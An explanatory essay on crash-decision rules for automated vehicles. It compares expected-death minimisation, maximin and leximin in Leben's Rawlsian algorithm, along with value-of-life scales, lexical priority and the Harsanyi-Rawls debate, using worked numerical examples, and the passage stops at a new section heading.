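# How machines should weigh risks to life: survival rules and value-of-life heuristics

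## What does a machine weigh when every option puts someone at risk?

Automated cars, rescue robots and the software that helps hospitals assign scarce treatment can all face situations where every available action puts someone at risk of dying. Their designers have to give them some rule for these situations, if only by default. Some proposals use survival rules, which rank actions by people's chances of staying alive and count other goods, such as speed or property, only afterwards, if at all. Other proposals start from value-of-life heuristics, the simple scales or rules of thumb that people use to weigh lives or risks to life, or that a model attributes to them. Examples include "save the larger group" and "children first".

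Most of the worked examples involve cars, but other machines can face the same choice. In Communications of the ACM, Samuel Greengard described a drone that must either come down in a crowd or hit a building, sending debris onto passers-by.

### From estimates to a choice

At best, the machine has an estimate of each nearby person's probability of death, and perhaps of injury, for every action it could take. These estimates alone don't determine what it should do, so somebody has to supply a rule that uses them to choose one action.

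Driving always involves probabilities, because nobody can predict what other road users will do in the time a vehicle needs to stop. At 100 km/h, a loaded tractor-trailer needs eight seconds to stop and a passenger car needs three, according to Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*. He contrasts this with the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The bystander makes one decision and knows the outcome of each option, whereas a car has to make a series of decisions with uncertain information even about what is currently in front of it.

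In this example, a car with one passenger comes upon two pedestrians in the road and can either brake in its lane or swerve. The first three columns of figures give each person's chance of survival.

| Action | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Expected deaths | Lowest chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| Swerve | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

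An action's expected deaths are the sum of each person's probability of dying if the car takes that action. Braking gives 0.02 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.02, and swerving gives 0.60 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.70. In 100 identical emergencies, about 102 people would die if the car always braked and about 70 if it always swerved. A car that minimises expected deaths would therefore swerve.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst-off person fares best. A car following it compares the lowest figure in each row and picks the row where that figure is higher. Here, 0.50 is higher than 0.40, so the car brakes. The philosopher Derek Leben built a crash algorithm on this rule in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). Both rules use the same table and aim to keep people alive, but they lead to different actions because the first adds up everyone's risk, while maximin depends only on the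 person with the worst prospects.

A value-of-life scale is another way to choose between the options in the table. It gives each kind of potential victim a number, which researchers fit to the choices people make. The machine multiplies each person's probability of death by that person's number and adds the results. If everyone counts as 1, the total is the expected number of deaths. If the passenger counts as 2 and each pedestrian as 1, braking totals 0.04 + 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.04 and swerving totals 1.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.30, so the car brakes. Any passenger weight above about 1.55 has this effect. The scale can therefore agree with maximin for a different reason. It protects the passenger because it gives the passenger more weight, while maximin does so only because the passenger's 0.40 chance of survival under swerving is lower than anyone's under braking.

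The expected number of pedestrian deaths is the same whether or not the two pedestrians' fates are linked. If they stand so close together that an impact would kill both or spare both, braking has a 0.50 chance of killing both. If their fates are independent, braking has a 0.25 chance of killing both and a 0.50 chance of killing exactly one. The expected number of deaths is 1.00 in either case. Somebody who thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad as one would also need to know whether the pedestrians' fates are linked, which the table doesn't show.

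All of these figures are stipulated, and real estimates would be much less certain. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that object-recognition software makes mistakes and may miss a person's posture or orientation, which can greatly affect the outcome of a collision. They doubt that fine calculations of accident outcomes are worth much when the objects themselves are uncertain. This uncertainty matters more when the options are close. In the braking-or-swerving case, each pedestrian's chance of death under braking is set at 0.50. The maximin choice changes if the true chance is below 0.40, and the choice that minimises expected deaths changes if it is above 0.66. An error of ten or sixteen percentage points seems plausible for a judgement that a car must make in a fraction of a second. Better sensors would reduce the error but would not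 resolve the disagreement between the two rules.

### Three problems of combination

The braking-or-swerving case isolates the problem of combining risks across people, because it involves no money, delay or damage and the car acts only once. Philosophers use the term "aggregation" for combining several people's risks or losses into one judgement about an action. Minimising expected deaths aggregates fully, so enough small risks to some people can outweigh a large risk to one person, while maximin does not aggregate at all.

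Ordinary driving also involves weighing life against other goods. A patent that Google obtained shows how a single scale can do this. Teller and Lombrozo (2014), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, imagine a car waiting behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. Moving into the left-hand lane would give it a better view. The inventors assign each bad event a "risk magnitude", multiply it by the event's probability and add up the results:

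| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses useful information | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Another sensor loses useful information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
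| The move spoils a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The benefit of the move is a better view of the light. Knowing the light's state is worth 100, and the move raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30. If the car plans no right turn, the last row doesn't apply, so the penalties total 8 and the move scores plus 22. If the car does plan a right turn, the penalties total 58 and the score is minus 28.

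These numbers are illustrations in a patent, and it would be unfair to treat them as anyone's considered view of what a pedestrian is worth. The small chance of hitting a pedestrian carries the same penalty as the more likely loss of some camera data, and the missed turn carries a penalty fifty times as large. The numbers imply an exchange rate, whether or not anyone meant to set one, in which hitting one pedestrian is as bad as spoiling 2,000 right turns. Economists set such rates on purpose when they use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people will give up for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of that cut.

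A designer who finds any such rate repugnant can use lexical priority instead. One good has lexical priority over another when no amount of the second makes up for any loss of the first. The name comes from dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Suppose one route gives the passenger a 0.99999 chance of survival and takes forty minutes, while another gives 0.99998 and takes twenty. If survival has lexical priority over time, the car takes the slow route, and would do so even if the fast route took one minute. In the patent's example, a car that gave survival this priority would disregard the spoiled turn and the lost data, and would compare the two lanes only by the danger to life. A survival rule may also use maximin, which is a separate idea because it concerns how to compare people with one another, not how to rank survival against everything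 else.

Small risks add up over many actions. A single driver might reasonably ignore a 0.001% chance, or one in 100,000, of hitting a pedestrian during a lane change. But a rule in software runs in every car that carries the software, and over 100,000 such lane changes the expected number of pedestrians hit is one. The chance of at least one collision is about 63%. A designer who programmed the car to disregard every risk below one in 10,000 would miss this harm, because each lane change falls below that threshold. The risks can also accumulate for one person. Someone who faced that one-in-100,000 risk once a day for ten years would have about a 3.6% chance of being hit.

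A good rule can still give bad results when it is applied to each action separately. Suppose a car passes the same two people, Ana and Ben, at two successive junctions. (The risks here are unrealistically large to make the arithmetic easy to follow.) At the first junction it can make a tight turn that leaves Ana with a 0.90 chance of survival and Ben in no danger, or a wide turn that leaves each of them with a 0.91 chance. At the second junction the options are the same with the names exchanged. Maximin, the rule meant to protect the worst-off person, picks the wide turn both times because 0.91 is more than 0.90. Ana and Ben each end up with a 0.91 × 0.91, or about 0.83, chance of survival. If the car had made the tight turn both times, each would have had a 0.90 chance. Applying maximin to one action at a time therefore makes both people worse off. Anyone who proposes a rule has to say whether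 it applies to a single manoeuvre, a trip, or everything the machines will do over the years.

### Asimov's first law and the beginnings of machine ethics

The best-known rule for machines near people comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov formulated his three laws of robotics in 1940 with his editor, John W. Campbell, and used them in stories for decades. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. This law overrides the other two, which cover obedience and self-preservation.

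The first law cannot settle whether the car should brake or swerve. Braking exposes the pedestrians to harm, swerving exposes the passenger, and the clause about standing by rules out leaving the car on its course. Every option breaks the law, and the law does not rank breaches. It also does not account for probability, so the passenger's 0.02 risk of death under braking is as much a breach as the 0.60 risk under swerving.

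Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the stories as a long thought experiment in design and found this gap in several forms. Two people may be in equal danger, with no way to protect one except by sacrificing the other. A robot may have to choose between a likely small harm to one person and an unlikely grave harm to another, and on that question the stories conflict both with one another and with the strict wording of the law. Often every action puts somebody at risk. Asimov's characters rely on judgement. In his first robot story, a robot snatches a girl out of the way of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her, which is an injury but a reasonable one to cause. Later stories add explicit rules: a robot whose options are equally bad picks one unpredictably, and in one story robots "go by numbers" because finer judgements about people would delay a decision for too long.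 Going by numbers would make the car swerve, because two pedestrians outnumber one passenger, but that is a new rule about how to combine harms and can't be derived from the first law.

Applying Asimov's first law literally causes trouble even when protecting one person doesn't endanger another. Goodall notes that a car following the law might refuse to brake before a collision because braking would give its occupants whiplash.

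Goodall's 2014 chapter took the problem from machine ethics, a field that tries to build artificial agents that can behave morally, and applied it to automated vehicles. One of the field's early programs, Jeremy, scored an action by multiplying the intensity, duration and probability of its effects, which the user had to estimate. Goodall expected engineers to object that crashes requiring a moral decision are extremely rare, and he replied that drivers make such decisions constantly. A driver who crosses the centre line to give a cyclist more room shifts some risk from the cyclist onto oncoming traffic, and a car that does the same needs some basis for deciding how much risk to shift. This seems right, and it makes the braking-or-swerving case somewhat less strange, because the risks in that case are larger versions of those that occur on every drive.

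Control software has nearly the same gap as the first law. Gerdes and Thornton describe two ways to program a car's priorities. A cost function puts a weight on each undesirable thing, such as straying from the intended path or jerking the steering wheel, and the software looks for the steering and braking commands with the lowest total. A constraint excludes some paths altogether. "Never collide" works as a constraint in nearly all traffic because some path without a collision exists. In a true dilemma there is no such path, so the mathematical problem has no solution. Engineers usually soften the constraint so that, when no path satisfies it, the software puts a very large weight on violating it and looks for the least bad violation. The prohibition therefore becomes a weight in the emergencies people wrote it for, and someone must have chosen that weight beforehand.

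Gerdes and Thornton suggest ranking collisions by what the car would hit. Its first priority is to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then everything else. The car only has to recognise the object, without estimating injuries. If it must either brake and hit pedestrians or swerve into a wall, it swerves, even if the pedestrians would have a 0.99 chance of surviving and the passenger almost none. They accept that this ranking will sometimes produce a worse outcome than a full calculation would, but think society might tolerate that in rare crashes for the sake of a clear rule that current sensors can support.

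## How does a rule that puts survival first choose?

In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, Derek Leben has the car estimate each person's chance of survival under each action, which Gerdes and Thornton's ranking of collisions does not require. The car then finds the action that a self-interested person would accept without knowing whose place they would take. This idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, and Leben follows him in holding that such a person would use maximin.

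The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate each person's chance of survival under each action.
2. Find the lowest chance under each action.
3. Choose the action whose lowest chance is highest.
4. If several actions tie, strike out one copy of the tied figure from each and compare the lowest figures that remain. Repeat until one action wins. If no figures remain, choose at random.

Step 4 is leximin, in the form that Leben (2019), in *Ethics for Robots*, gave it when he expanded the algorithm into a book.

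In the braking-or-swerving case, the car chooses braking at step 3 and never reaches step 4. The choice depends only on the two lowest figures, 0.50 and 0.40. If the passenger's chance of surviving under braking fell from 0.98 to 0.60, the car would still brake.

Leben expects the estimates to come from large databases of past accidents. If 95 out of 100 people of similar age and size survived a certain kind of impact, the next person's chance of survival is 95%. For collisions, he lists relative speed, angle of impact, how much protection the person has, and the person's size and age where sensors can supply them. The car makes a separate estimate for each person, so if it has one passenger and might hit a vehicle carrying three people, it needs four estimates for that path. It also has to estimate how likely the collision is, which Leben treats as a separate calculation.

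The algorithm measures only survival in a collision. Leben uses survival as a stand-in for health in general, on a single scale of injury that ends in death, partly because there is plenty of data on road deaths. He says he is willing to revise this choice. Taken literally, it means that a crash that gives someone a 0.99 chance of surviving but is certain to paralyse them counts as better than one that gives them a 0.98 chance of surviving and no risk of other injury.

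Leben predicts that over millions of interactions, a car that adds up everyone's risk would have fewer collisions, while a maximin car might have fewer fatal ones. He proposes a simulation to test this but reports no results. The braking-or-swerving case only weakly supports the prediction about fatal collisions. Maximin chooses braking, which makes a fatal crash less likely if the two pedestrians live or die together (a 0.51 chance of at least one death, against 0.62 for swerving) but more likely if their fates are independent (about 0.76, against 0.64).

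### Breaking ties

Suppose swerving would leave the passenger with a 0.50 chance of survival instead of 0.40. Both actions now have a lowest figure of 0.50, so step 4 applies. Leximin removes one 0.50 from each, which leaves 0.98 and 0.50 for braking, and 0.95 and 0.95 for swerving. The car swerves because the lowest remaining figure is now higher for swerving than for braking.

Leben had earlier defended a different tie-break, called Maximin+, which removes every copy of the tied figure at once. That leaves 0.98 for braking and two figures of 0.95 for swerving, so the car brakes. Two people then face a 0.50 chance of survival, when only one would have if the car had swerved.

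Leben gave up Maximin+ because it can miss an improvement that makes nobody worse off. For example, giving three people 1, 2 and 2 units of some good is better for the second person than giving them 1, 1 and 2, and no worse for the others. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. Maximin+ removes every 1 from both distributions, which leaves only 2s, so it chooses at random. Leximin removes only one 1 from each, compares the next-lowest values, 2 and 1, and chooses the first distribution. Leben proves in a note that leximin always prefers a Pareto improvement to the original distribution.

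Exact ties will be rare if the car's estimates can take any value between 0 and 1. If swerving gave the passenger a 0.49 chance of survival, the car would brake, just as it did at 0.40. Rounding would make ties more common, because a car that rounded to the nearest tenth would treat 0.46 as 0.50 and swerve. The engineer who decides how coarsely to round would therefore also decide, perhaps without noticing, how often the tie-break applies.

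### The ethics engine

The book extends the algorithm beyond collisions. Leben models his "ethics engine" on a chess program, which represents the pieces, maps the possible moves, scores the resulting positions and selects a move. The ethics engine represents the people affected and what each has now. It then maps the available actions and their likely outcomes, scores each outcome by how much each person gains or loses, and applies leximin to the scores to choose an action. If there is time, people can correct their own scores by giving or refusing consent.

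What the engine counts is primary goods, which everyone is assumed to want because they are necessary for pursuing anything else. Leben lists life, health, opportunity and essential resources. His worked example has two people, Ethan, who starts with 12 units, and Sean, who starts with 34. The engine has three actions to choose from:

| Action | Ethan ends with | Sean ends with | Ethan's change | Sean's change | Lowest change |
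|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | −9 | −30 | −30 |
| B | 33 | 48 | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| C | 28 | 59 | +16 | +25 | +16 |

The engine picks C because C's lowest change is the highest of the three. The book gives Ethan's change under C as 14, but a rise from 12 to 28 is 16. C wins outright with the correct figure, whereas with 14 it would tie with B and win only on the tie-break, by 25 to 21.

Scoring changes instead of end states makes a larger difference. Ethan has less than Sean at the start and under every action. If the engine compared end states, it would pick B, which leaves Ethan with 33 units, over C, which leaves him with 28. Instead it picks C, which leaves Sean 11 units richer than B would. That is an odd result for a theory named after Rawls, because he defines the worst-off as those who have least, not those who gain least.

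Leben defends the choice with an example about health. One person starts with 90 units and five others with 5 each. One action would leave all six with 30. The other, in the book's table, would leave the healthy person with 99 and the others with 10 each. Maximin chooses the first action if it compares end states, because the worst-off person would have 30 rather than 10. It chooses the second if it compares changes, because the first takes 60 units from the healthy person while the second gives everyone at least 5. Leben thinks it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve other people's condition, and many people would agree when the good is health. But someone who might turn out to be any of the six has an obvious reason to prefer ending with 30 over a likely 10, and Leben gives little argument for why they should care more about the size of the change.

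In a collision, the two ways of scoring usually agree, because before the emergency everyone had nearly the same high chance of surviving the next minute. Hospital patients' initial chances of survival can differ widely. Suppose moving equipment from one patient to another would lower the first patient's chance of survival from 0.95 to 0.85 and raise the second's from 0.30 to 0.60. Maximin over end states requires moving the equipment, because the lowest chance of survival would then be 0.60 instead of 0.30. Maximin over changes requires leaving it in place, because a loss of 0.10 is worse than no change.

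### Applying the rule to a sequence of actions

Leben also says the engine should look ahead by listing the lowest payoff at each step of a path and applying leximin to these lists. He wants to keep the engine from exposing somebody to terrible harm at one step for the sake of greater benefits later. In his example, the lowest payoffs are 4, 9 and −1 on one path and 4, 7 and 5 on another. He names the first path as the winner and gives its minimum as 4, but its minimum is −1. The second path has a minimum of 4 and wins under his rule.

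This method doesn't help Ana and Ben, whom the same car passes at successive junctions. Two wide turns give the list 0.91, 0.91, and two tight turns give 0.90, 0.90, so leximin still picks the wide turns, which are worse for both of them. This happens because the list records the worst payoff at each step but not who receives it. To avoid the mistake, the engine would have to calculate each person's chance of surviving the whole path before finding the lowest.

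The forum post *Towards Just AI Systems* makes a similar objection to several attempts to build Rawls's ideas into software, including Leben's 2017 paper. Even if each model satisfies a maximin rule, all the models together may leave the worst-off people worse off than they could be.

### Life among the other primary goods

The crash algorithm counts only survival, but the general engine by default gives survival the same weight as every other primary good. People differ over how much safety they would give up for liberty, and Leben thinks nobody in the original position could know which view they would hold. He therefore applies maximin inside each person's life as well. The engine compares what the person stands to lose in each category and avoids the largest loss. It may restrict somebody's movements to save their life, or injure them slightly to free them from a kidnapper.

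So life has no lexical priority over the other primary goods. The engine could accept a small cut in someone's chance of survival to prevent a large loss of opportunity, which seems sensible, but it needs a common scale for the two. Leben suggests measuring opportunity by how often a group takes part in ordinary activities such as having a career or owning a home. If blind people make up 0.01% of the population but only 0.001% of the people in a broad sample of those activities, he says, blindness restricts opportunity by 10%. The figures actually imply a restriction of 90%, since participation is a tenth of what one would expect. If a point of opportunity trades equally against a point of survival, blindness is as bad as a 10% risk of death on his stated figure and a 90% risk on the corrected one. Neither number comes from asking blind people, and the second is hard to believe. Leben calls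 the measure crude, and equal weighting means very little without a better one.

One of Leben's designs for a navigation system also weighs reaching the destination against survival. He pictures the road as a landscape in which the destination is a low point and each possible collision is a hill, whose height depends on the harm to the worst-off person. The car rolls downhill. Since the software adds the two slopes together, a strong enough pull towards the destination can carry the car over a hill. Leben accepts this, comparing it to the way self-interest can sometimes overpower a person's moral reasons. A designer who wanted survival always to come first would have to keep the two slopes separate.

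### From the original position to maximin

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. In this thought experiment, which he called the original position, a "veil of ignorance" hides from people what sets them apart, such as their age, ethnicity, beliefs and plans. They still know what they have in common, such as the need for food and sleep, as well as the general facts of psychology and economics. Leben gives the example of a proposal to enslave all Norwegians, which no self-interested person behind the veil would accept because they might turn out to be Norwegian.

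Leben concludes that such a person would want the worst position to be as good as possible. In the car case, they must choose between braking and swerving when they could be the passenger or either pedestrian. The worst position is less dangerous if the car brakes, so they choose braking.

The economist John Harsanyi accepted the idea of choosing behind a veil but rejected maximin. A rational person, he argued, would consider how likely each position was as well as how bad it was, and would choose the highest expected value, which is the sum of the possible payoffs with each multiplied by its probability. Leben illustrates the dispute with a game he calls Reverse Russian Roulette, in which six people pull the trigger of a six-chambered gun and hope to get the bullet:

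| Distribution | One person gets | Each of the other five gets | Expected value behind the veil | Lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 120 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Equal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Someone with a one-in-six chance of being each person can expect 120 ÷ 6 = 20 units from the unequal distribution and 10 from the equal one. Harsanyi's reasoning therefore favours the unequal distribution, whereas maximin favours the equal one. Because the chances are equal, the distribution with the highest expected value is also the one with the highest total.

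Harsanyi's conclusion seems harsh here partly because the units measure goods rather than the benefit people get from them. Most people benefit more from their first 10 units of food or money than from the last 10 of 120, and someone who thinks so can refuse the gamble without adopting maximin. If the benefit of a share were its square root, for example, the gamble would be worth about 1.8 and the equal share about 3.2.

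This kind of caution doesn't apply to survival. A person either lives or dies, so someone who cares only about living should want the highest chance of it. If they are equally likely to be any of the three people in the braking-or-swerving case, their overall chance is (0.98 + 0.50 + 0.50) ÷ 3 = 0.66 if the car brakes, and (0.40 + 0.95 + 0.95) ÷ 3 = 0.77 if it swerves. However cautious they are, they have no reason to prefer 0.66. Harsanyi's argument is therefore stronger for Leben's cars than for the distributions of wealth that Rawls mainly wrote about.

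### Leben's reply about missing numbers

Leben agrees that a self-interested person should maximise expected value when they know the probabilities, but he denies that anyone in the original position knows them. Following Rawls, he uses a "thick" veil, which also hides how many people hold each position. A chooser knows that somebody gets 0 in the unequal distribution, but not whether five people do or five million. Without that number they can't work out their own chance of getting 0, so, Leben argues, they should play it safe.

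Maximin doesn't follow even if we grant the thick veil. A person who doesn't know the probabilities can't calculate an expected value, but they could use a rule other than maximin. For example, they might treat the two visible positions as equally likely, which would make the unequal distribution worth an average of 60 units, compared with 10 for the alternative. That may be reckless, but maximin errs just as far toward caution. If the unlucky share rose from 0 to 9.9, maximin would still require giving up any chance of 120 to avoid losing a tenth of a unit. Leben needs a reason for such extreme caution beyond ignorance of the probabilities.

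Using a thick veil, which hides the numbers, also needs a defence, because the car has detected one passenger and two pedestrians. Leben says that hiding the numbers makes everyone's interests identical. If people knew that only one person in 50 was paralysed, they could treat paralysis as a 2% risk and agree to neglect it. But a thinner veil, which reveals the numbers but not who is who, makes their interests identical too, since all 50 people face the same 2% risk and would choose the same way. The thick veil also stops the size of a group from counting against the person who is worst off. There may be good moral reasons for that, but the argument from missing numbers depends on those reasons and doesn't provide them.

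In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno et al. (2023) asked people to judge dilemmas about automated vehicles from behind either a Rawlsian veil or one based on Harsanyi's equal chances. The veil affected their judgements, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received the information, so it is hard to treat such choices as evidence for either rule.

### Leben's reply about cooperation

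The other reply does not rely on the original position. Leben holds that morality evolved to help self-interested creatures cooperate, and that moral theories are attempts to do the same job more consistently. He therefore tests them on games in which everyone does badly if each player pursues their own interests. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect, though both would have preferred mutual cooperation. Leben calls a theory successful if it always leads to an outcome better for each player than the one self-interest produces.

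The table lists Ethan's payoff, then Sean's, in three versions of the game. Leben uses the standard and "repugnant" versions. The uneven version further tests his claim.

| What they do | Standard | Repugnant | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 6 |
| Ethan cooperates, Sean defects | 0, 3 | 0, 1,000 | 0, 7 |
| Ethan defects, Sean cooperates | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 5 |

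In the standard game, maximin and a rule that maximises the total both pick mutual cooperation. In the repugnant game, the total is highest, at 1,000, when Sean exploits Ethan, so the rule that maximises the total requires Ethan to let him. Maximin still picks mutual cooperation, because its minimum of 2 is the highest among the four outcomes. Leben takes this as his main evidence that maximin is the better rule, and claims that leximin will produce cooperation in any game of this type.

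The uneven game is a counterexample to that claim. Each player still does better by defecting, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The lowest payoffs in the four outcomes are 2, 0, 3 and 1, so maximin picks the outcome with 3, in which Ethan defects and Sean cooperates. Sean gets 3, but he would get 5 if both defected. Maximin therefore fails Leben's test, while choosing the highest total, 2 + 6 = 8, gives mutual cooperation. His proof about Pareto improvements doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that no available outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody than the one maximin picks. A player can still end up worse off than under mutual defection.

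Scoring each player's gain or loss can repair the failure. Compared with mutual defection, mutual cooperation gives each player +1, while the outcome maximin originally chose gives Ethan +2 and Sean −2. Maximin applied to these changes picks mutual cooperation, and it will always pick an outcome that benefits everyone if one exists. This is a better argument for scoring changes than the one Leben gives, but it requires the engine to measure from what would happen if nobody cooperated, not from what people have now.

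Other rules also pass these tests. For example, choosing the outcome with the highest product of the two payoffs leads to mutual cooperation in all three games. The repugnant game shows that maximising the total can require one person to submit to exploitation, so the reply does succeed against that rule, but it doesn't show that maximin is the only alternative.

It is also unclear what the games imply for a crash. Braking is better for the pedestrians and swerving is better for the passenger, so neither action is better for everyone, and the test doesn't settle which to choose. It might do so over a lifetime of journeys. If three people took turns at being the passenger and the two pedestrians, a policy of swerving would give each of them an average chance of survival of 0.77 per emergency, against 0.66 for braking. All three would do better if their cars swerved, which is the kind of mutual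 benefit that Leben's test favors.

### When people face equal losses

Leben grants Harsanyi that the number of people harmed can matter when people face losses of the same size, and he uses the trolley problem to show how. If the bystander does nothing, five people lose 99 units each and one loses nothing. If the bystander diverts the trolley, one person loses 99 and the other five lose nothing. The lowest figure is −99 either way. Leximin removes one −99 from each side and compares the next-lowest figures, which are −99 for doing nothing and 0 for diverting, so it chooses to divert the trolley. Maximin+ removes every −99 from both sides, which leaves only zeros, so it chooses at random.

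This fits poorly with the thick veil, because someone who can't see how many people hold each position can't tell five losses from one. Leben still believes that Rawls would have endorsed Maximin+ because it makes this distinction. He adopts leximin mainly because it never overlooks a Pareto improvement. In a note he adds that equal suffering is worse when it happens to more people, and he cites a similar argument by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon that a person can fairly complain if a rule simply lumps their loss in with other people's. Both points seem right, but they are also reasons to let the chooser see how many people hold each position, as Harsanyi wanted.

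Leben lets the number of people affected decide only when their losses are equal, so that many small benefits can never outweigh one person's grave loss. This restriction also applies when the losses are all grave and almost equal. If each of the five people on the main track would have a 0.02 chance of survival with the trolley on its course, and the one person on the side track would have the same chance if it were diverted, leximin diverts the trolley, and the expected deaths are 0.98. If the single person's chance were 0.01 instead, leximin would leave the trolley on its course, and the expected deaths would be 4.90. Keeling (2018) is among the critics who reject the algorithm, in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*.

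## Should the number of people at risk count?

In the braking-or-swerving case, maximin chooses braking because the lowest chance of survival is 0.50 if the car brakes and 0.40 if it swerves. It would still choose braking if a hundred pedestrians stood in the road instead of two. The first three rows of this table add pedestrians without changing anyone's chance of survival. In the last row, the passenger's chance is 0.50 if the car brakes and 0.499 if it swerves.

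| Pedestrians | Expected deaths, braking | Expected deaths, swerving | Lowest chance, braking | Lowest chance, swerving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 5.02 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 50.02 | 5.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 100, smaller gap | 50.50 | 5.50 | 0.50 | 0.499 |

The result in the last row is the hardest to accept. Braking raises one person's chance of survival from 0.499 to 0.50 but lowers a hundred other people's chances from 0.95 to 0.50, which adds 45 expected deaths. A car that follows maximin still brakes, because braking raises the lowest chance of survival. Leximin gives the same result because 0.499 and 0.50 are not tied.

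An engineer could program the car to treat close figures as ties. Suppose differences below 0.01 don't count, and the car can choose among three actions that each affect two people. Action X gives them survival chances of 0.500 and 0.60, Y gives 0.495 and 0.70, and Z gives 0.490 and 0.80. Y beats X because their lowest figures count as tied and Y's second figure is higher. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z because their lowest figures differ by 0.01, which counts, so the car has no best action. Rounding every figure first avoids this cycle, but two nearly equal chances can still round to different values.

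Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post about Leben's first paper, has an example that depends on a similarly small difference. Four pedestrians would each have a 0.05 chance of surviving if the car braked, and the passenger would have a 0.01 chance if it swerved. If everyone out of the car's path has a 0.99 chance, braking means 3.81 expected deaths and swerving means 1.03. Maximin selects braking. If the two low figures are swapped, giving the pedestrians 0.01 and the passenger 0.05, maximin selects swerving, although the expected deaths barely change (3.97 for braking and 0.99 for swerving).

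According to the post, Leben replies that the result looks less strange to someone who has accepted the thick veil, and that every moral rule gives strange results somewhere if people follow it consistently. The second point is true, but it applies equally to maximin's rivals and doesn't explain why a thousandth of a chance for one person should be worth 45 expected deaths.

Because only the lowest chance of survival matters, people can also benefit from being more fragile. Suppose a seat belt would raise the passenger's chance of surviving the swerve from 0.40 to 0.60. The car would swerve if the passenger wore the belt but brake if they didn't, and braking would probably give them a chance much closer to 0.98. Philosophical Disquisitions reasonably plays down this incentive to avoid precautions, because such dilemmas are rare and precautions help in all other situations on the road.

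### What would somebody behind the veil risk?

Keeling's critique depends partly on which gambles people in the original position would accept. His argument uses the Archimedean property, a standard assumption in expected utility theory. Suppose somebody prefers C to B and B to A. The property requires them to prefer a gamble between C and A to getting B for certain if the chance of A is small enough, and to prefer B if the chance of C is small enough. Roughly, no outcome is so bad that people should refuse any chance of it, however small, for the sake of something better.

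Maximin violates this requirement. In the last row of the table, A is a 0.499 chance of survival, B is a 0.50 chance and C is a 0.95 chance. If the car swerves, someone who is equally likely to be any of the 101 people gets C with probability 100/101 and A with probability 1/101. Their overall chance of living is about 0.946, against 0.50 if the car brakes. Maximin still requires braking, and would even with a million pedestrians, because under maximin no probability ε of getting A is small enough to justify swerving.

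Leben can reply that the thick veil hides ε, so the chooser can't tell whether one person in 101 is in the worst position or nearly everyone is. This reply depends on the case for hiding the numbers. He could also reject the assumption itself. In *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, Daskal (2015) traces the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls to a closely related axiom, continuity, which holds that whenever B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A follower of Rawls might deny this when A is slavery and C is a higher income, arguing that no extra income is worth any risk of slavery.

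It is much harder to deny in a crash, where only survival is at stake. A gamble that gives a 0.95 chance of survival about once in 450 times, and a 0.499 chance otherwise, has an overall survival chance of 0.50. Someone who cares only about living has no reason to distinguish it from a plain 0.50 chance.

The people in Leben's original position would need to value a chance of survival apart from the survival it may bring, and Keeling questions that as well. He notes that survival is a primary good, but says it isn't obvious that a probability of survival is one. Those in the original position are choosing between gambles for a primary good. If the rule distributed survival itself, the worst outcome of both braking and swerving would be that somebody dies, and maximin would result in a tie in almost every emergency. Leben's algorithm avoids these ties only because it treats chances as goods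 that people hold, like shares of income.

There is some reason to treat chances of survival as valuable in themselves. Patients compete for places on drug trials, and a person whom someone else puts in grave danger seems to have a complaint even if they escape unhurt. Still, a chance of survival seems to matter because survival does, so it is odd to give the smallest chance absolute priority over everyone's actual prospects of living.

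A less extreme rule could keep chances as the thing it distributes and give extra weight to the smaller ones. Buchak, in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, argues from an intuitive principle about risk-taking that everyone's interests matter but those of the worse-off matter more. One formula in this spirit starts with the lowest chance, then adds each improvement on it multiplied by the square of the share of people who enjoy that improvement. Squaring makes gains that reach only a few people count for less. In the original braking-or-swerving case:

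- Braking scores 0.50 + (1/3)² × 0.48, or about 0.55.
- Swerving scores 0.40 + (2/3)² × 0.55, or about 0.64.

The car swerves whether the power is two or three, and brakes only when it is above about four. So in this case a designer can give the worst-off person a good deal of extra weight without getting the same result as maximin.

### Comparing claims one at a time

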